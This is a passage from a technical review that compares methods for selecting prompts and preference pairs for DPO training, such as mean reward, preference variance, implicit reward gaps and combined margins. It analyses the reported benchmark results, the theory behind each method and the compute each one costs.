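The comparison with random selection is more useful. On AlpacaEval 2, Tulu scored 38.89 when trained on the easiest 30% of prompts, 33.48 on a random 30% and 34.37 on the full set. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 40.1, 34.1 and 38.8. Mistral gained 3.6 points over random selection on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.9 on Arena-Hard. Among the subset sizes tested, 30% gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 scores, so the gains on that benchmark may be slightly overstated. With two other reward models, Tulu still gained 4.3 and 5.1 points over random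 selection, and its answers were only 3% to 5% longer.

Averaging rewards has a theoretical weakness because a reward model normally learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. As in DPO, any amount that a prompt adds to every reward cancels out, so training does not fix how high rewards should be for one prompt relative to another. This affects a prompt's average reward but not the differences between its responses' rewards. In practice, the average can't be arbitrary, because the rankings from two reward models had a correlation of 0.72. It could reflect topic, since *CoT-Self-Instruct* found that typical rewards vary between topics. A random control with the same mix of topics would test this.

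### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure how much a prompt's responses differ in reward. They sample $n$ responses and convert each difference into a probability that one response beats the other:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\bigr), \qquad \text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

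The variance is zero if all the responses get the same reward, because every probability is then 0.5, and it can be at most 0.25. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because the answers are nearly identical, while "How to hack a computer?" has a high variance because some responses comply and others refuse.

The theoretical argument is that a prompt's DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$, where the variance is computed from the implicit rewards of the model being trained. The bound is loose, since an eightfold fall in variance only halves it. The proof also assumes that both responses are drawn at random from the model, without accounting for which one the label favours. At the first step of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so the bound implies a gradient of zero, but DPO on labelled pairs gives every pair a weight of 0.50. The theorem therefore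 explains little about ordinary DPO, and the case for preference variance depends on the experiments.

In those experiments, Guo and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and paired the highest-reward response with the lowest. They ranked the prompts and trained on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
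|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

On Arena-Hard, the highest half beat the random half by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Each score has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so no single lead is convincing, but all eight differences are in the same direction. A second set of runs with a smaller $\beta$ gave the same order at the top, although three of its Arena-Hard scores are identical to those in the first set, which looks like a copying error.

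The researchers also compared preference variance with selecting the largest reward gaps, using reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Preference variance performed better with all three. The length-controlled win rates don't support the researchers' conclusion that its lead widens with the weakest reward model. On the HH dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the lead was 0.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter model, 2.1 with the 3-billion and 1.1 with the 1-billion.

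In a final test, training on the original UltraFeedback pairs for the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave 34.3, compared with 32.5 for training on all the pairs. The test did not include a random 10% of prompts for comparison.

### Ranking finished pairs

The other three methods can't start until a pair exists. Selective DPO, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), measures how well other models handle the pair. It first trains several reference models with DPO, then scores each pair with three that did not train on it. If $u_k$ is the implicit reward margin under reference model $k$, the validation loss is

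$$\text{VL}(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} -\log \sigma(u_k).$$

A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, a margin of zero gives 0.69, and a margin of −3 gives 3.05. A high loss therefore means the models order the pair incorrectly or can barely separate the two responses. Gao and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the lowest losses and train on them from easiest to hardest. They found that models learn examples in a consistent order across training runs, and that the hardest examples reduced performance for four models on two datasets. Removing those examples raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 points over ordinary DPO.

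Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use nearly the same quantity but select pairs from the opposite end of the ranking. Their score is the implicit reward gap from the DPO loss, $\Delta r = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$, with an existing preference-trained model as $\pi_\theta$ and its earlier checkpoint as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Neither is the model they then train, so the score reflects another model's implicit rewards. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose rewards a model has not yet separated.

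On four datasets, training Tulu-3-8B-SFT on this selection gave a length-controlled win rate 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10%. Each gain is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points by the earlier formula if the correlation is 0.5. The evidence is stronger for training reward models. On one dataset, reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps reached 75.9% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 73.0% for the longest pairs and 71.9% for random pairs.

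Qi and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, which matched random selection on one dataset and did worse on the other three. This is a weak replication because they kept 10% of the pairs instead of half, and they describe the method as favouring large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is different from the validation-loss rule. They also class UltraFeedback as synthetic, since an automated system scored its responses. Guo and colleagues call the same labels human, so their 10% result is not direct evidence about saving human annotation.

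The third method, BeeS, combines margins from a reward model with implicit margins from a small language model. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset and compare its probabilities before and after. They rescale each margin to a probability $p_k$ that the chosen response is better, then combine the $K$ probabilities:

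$$P = \frac{\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k}{\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k + \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-p_k)}.$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is $0.72/(0.72+0.02) = 0.97$, but with 0.9 and 0.1 it is only 0.50. A pair therefore needs support from both sources to rank near the top. The formula treats the sources as independent, and their margins were only weakly correlated. Implicit margins from 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, however, agreed closely.

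Deng and colleagues combined the implicit margin with a reward model's margin to select 6,000 pairs, or 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. The length-controlled win rate was 30.03%, compared with 22.74% for 6,000 random pairs and 28.64% for the full dataset. With pairs built from the model's own responses, the win rate was 36.36% for the selected pairs, 31.51% for random pairs and 32.31% for the full dataset. Using only the better of the two margins gave most of the benefit, with win rates of 29.71% in the first experiment and 35.10% in the second. The better margin was the implicit one in the first experiment and the reward model's in the second, so combining them avoids having to guess which to use.

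### Why the methods disagree

Label noise is the most obvious explanation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the better response with probability $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$ when the true rewards differ by 0.2, and $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ when they differ by 2. About 45 of every 100 labels for the small-gap pairs would therefore push the model in the wrong direction. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs near 0.5 are the most informative because they have the highest entropy, but entropy is just as high when the label is random. In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues warn that such ambiguous pairs can dominate the DPO gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences.

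Deng and colleagues tested the direction by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from different parts of each ranking. They used the TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH and UltraFeedback datasets, and measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Reward model margin, largest | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
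| Reward model margin, nearest zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Reward model margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, largest | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, nearest zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Combined margins (BeeS) | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with the most negative margins did far worse. Selecting pairs by the difference in instruction-following difficulty (IFD) between the two responses gave erratic results. Pairs with the largest positive differences gave 1.75 on TL;DR and 72.05 on UltraFeedback.

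These results are hard to reconcile with those of Qi and colleagues, who rank gaps by numerical value, not absolute value, so a gap of −5 ranks ahead of a gap of zero. If at least 10% of pairs have negative gaps, which seems likely given how often reward models disagree with labels, their method keeps only pairs that the scoring model orders opposite to the label. That contradicts their theory, which treats negative gaps as undesirable. One possible reason the method still worked is that their scoring model learned its preferences from other data. A negative gap could then mean that the dataset contains preferences that the model hasn't learned, whereas with a model trained on a sample of the same dataset, it suggests that the label conflicts with the others.

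Very large margins can also be a problem, so removing label noise can't be the whole answer. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two models on each third. The loss on separate test pairs rose with low-influence pairs. With high-influence pairs, it fell and then rose again, a sign of overfitting. It fell steadily only with the middle third. For one of the models, implicit margins had a correlation of about 0.67 with influence, so a margin filter could help by removing pairs at either end, depending on where a dataset has more bad pairs. The models had about 1 billion parameters or fewer, and this part of the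 study measured loss instead of response quality.

Model capacity is another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues found that more capable models tolerate harder examples. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, training on the hardest quarter left Tulu 5.3 points behind but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less than half a point behind. Both are Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, so the difference must come from their later training, not their size. Results from Deng and colleagues fit the same pattern. Pairs with similar IFD for both responses beat random pairs by 3.4 to 5.5 points when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but by 1.6 points or not at all when it started from a base model with only basic instruction tuning.

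Low-quality chosen responses don't seem to be why hard prompts are harmful. Xiao and colleagues gave Tulu better chosen responses for the hard prompts, first by sampling 20 responses and then by using a 70-billion-parameter model's responses. Neither method clearly beat the score of 34.37 from training on the full dataset, and one version with the larger model's responses scored only 26.08. That drop might come from using responses in another model's style, so the test does not isolate the effect of difficulty very well.

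A reward model can give some pairs in a fixed dataset a negative margin, meaning it scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Its margin can't be negative when it picks the best and worst of a model's own responses itself, so the lowest-ranked pairs are mostly near-ties. A second reward model can still disagree with the order. Deng and colleagues found many such ambiguous pairs in on-policy data, and BeeS still helped when they repeated sampling and training over three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs in each round gave a final win rate of 48.49, compared with 44.51 when they kept all of them.

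The remaining conflict is between RIP, which keeps prompts with small reward gaps, and preference variance, which favours prompts whose responses differ. Both used on-policy pairs from the same Llama model. An invented example shows how the two rules can favour different prompts.

| Prompt | Complexity score | Rewards of five responses | Mean | Preference variance | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
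| Name the capital of Australia | 1 | 3.1, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Plan a school trip with a budget and dietary needs | 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| "Make it shorter", with no text attached | 1 | 1, 0, −1, −3, −5 | −1.6 | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| Prove a theorem that is beyond the model | 6 | −2, −2, −2.5, −2.5, −3 | −2.4 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Suppose we keep only two prompts. Selecting by mean reward keeps the capital and trip prompts, selecting by preference variance keeps the trip prompt and the broken request, and selecting by a small gap keeps the capital and proof prompts. Selecting by complexity score keeps the trip and proof prompts. "Hard" means a low reward when we use mean reward and demanding text when we use a complexity score. Preference variance and gaps do not measure hardness.

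WildChat contains many broken requests, so a large reward gap there may often indicate a bad prompt. UltraFeedback is cleaner, so a large gap is more likely to reflect skill. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because preference variance also worked on Chatbot Arena prompts, which, like WildChat's, come from real users. The number of samples may also matter, since the worst of 64 responses can be a rare failure that five samples would miss. The mean-reward result agrees better with RIP, whose most useful rule on WildChat keeps prompts where even the lowest-rated response has a high reward. Two teams with different prompts and reward models thus found that prompts whose responses consistently earn high rewards make better training data.

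### Do judges recognise what a model finds hard?

A judge's difficulty label could replace sampling responses if it matched the measured difficulty. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 200 prompts from each quarter of their ranking on a scale from 1 to 10. They then sorted the ratings into four equal groups, and more than 85% matched the measured quarter. They don't report a correlation coefficient.

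The 85% agreement is surprisingly high. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, exact agreement in 85% of cases requires a correlation of about 0.98. The measured rankings for Tulu and a Llama model had a correlation of only 0.68, and about 60% of the prompts in one model's hardest quarter were also in the other's. It would be odd if GPT-4o's labels matched Tulu's results far better than another model's results did. If adjacent groups counted as agreement, 85% would be much less impressive, because two unrelated rankings would agree 62.5% of the time.

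In contrast, Davidson and colleagues found in their exam-question test that a judge's difficulty scores only weakly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Both results could be true, since exam questions have right answers and chat prompts mostly don't, but they don't show that a judge can generally replace sampling.

Tulu's performance rose steadily from the hardest quarter of prompts to the easiest. If the judge's difficulty labels match measured difficulty, keeping the most demanding prompts, as Deita does for instruction tuning, would select the worst ones for this model. If they don't match, the labels are little help in predicting how the model will respond. A team can check whether they match by sampling ten responses to each of 500 prompts and computing the rank correlation between mean reward and the judge's labels.

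### Counting the calls for 20,000 prompts

Suppose a team has 20,000 prompts with no responses and wants pairs for 6,000 of them. It will build each pair from five responses, or reuse the samples from the ranking step if there are more than five. The next table counts every text a judge or the trained model generates, every response a reward model scores, and every pass that computes a response's probability.

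| Selection method | Texts written | Responses scored | Probability passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Prompt judge, one rating | 50,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Preference variance, 5 samples | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Mean reward, 10 samples | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| RIP, 64 samples | 1,280,000 | 1,280,000 | 0 |
| DPO implicit reward gap | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Combined margins, second reward model | 100,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 |
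| Selective DPO | 100,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |

Computing the implicit reward gap takes four forward passes per pair, because two models each process two responses. Selective DPO takes eight, because three reference models and the frozen starting model each process both responses. Selective DPO also requires training the reference models, and BeeS requires training its small model.

Generating responses takes the most computing time, because a model produces a response one token at a time but can read a finished one in a single pass. Model size matters just as much. The judge in the *R.I.P.* experiments had 405 billion parameters and the trained model had 8 billion. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to size, so 20,000 ratings from that judge take about as much computation as a million texts of the same length from the smaller model. Ratings are usually shorter than chat responses,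 but rating a prompt with a large judge can still take more computation than sampling five or ten responses from the smaller model.

The order changes when the pairs already exist, because the implicit reward gap needs only its 80,000 passes and no new text. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to score the pairs and train on the best 10%, and 126 minutes to train on all of them. If people will label the pairs, ranking the prompts first saves 14,000 of the 20,000 labels, which could easily outweigh the cost of sampling.

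The responses can also come from a smaller model. The *R.I.P.* experiments, for example, used the 8B Llama model's responses to select prompts for the 70B model. The loss of accuracy may be acceptable, but Zhang and colleagues found that a preference pair that helps one model can harm another.

A reward model can bias the ranking, just as a judge can. If it favours long or heavily formatted answers, prompts that usually produce such answers will get a high mean reward, and prompts that produce them only some of the time will get a high variance. Reward models can also be unreliable on unfamiliar data. On HH, training on the pairs with the largest reward model margins produced a slightly worse model than training on random pairs. The main experiments on mean reward, preference variance and combined margins all used the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, so its errors could affect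 all of them. The evidence for mean reward depends least on that model, because Xiao and colleagues repeated their AlpacaEval 2 test with two other reward models.
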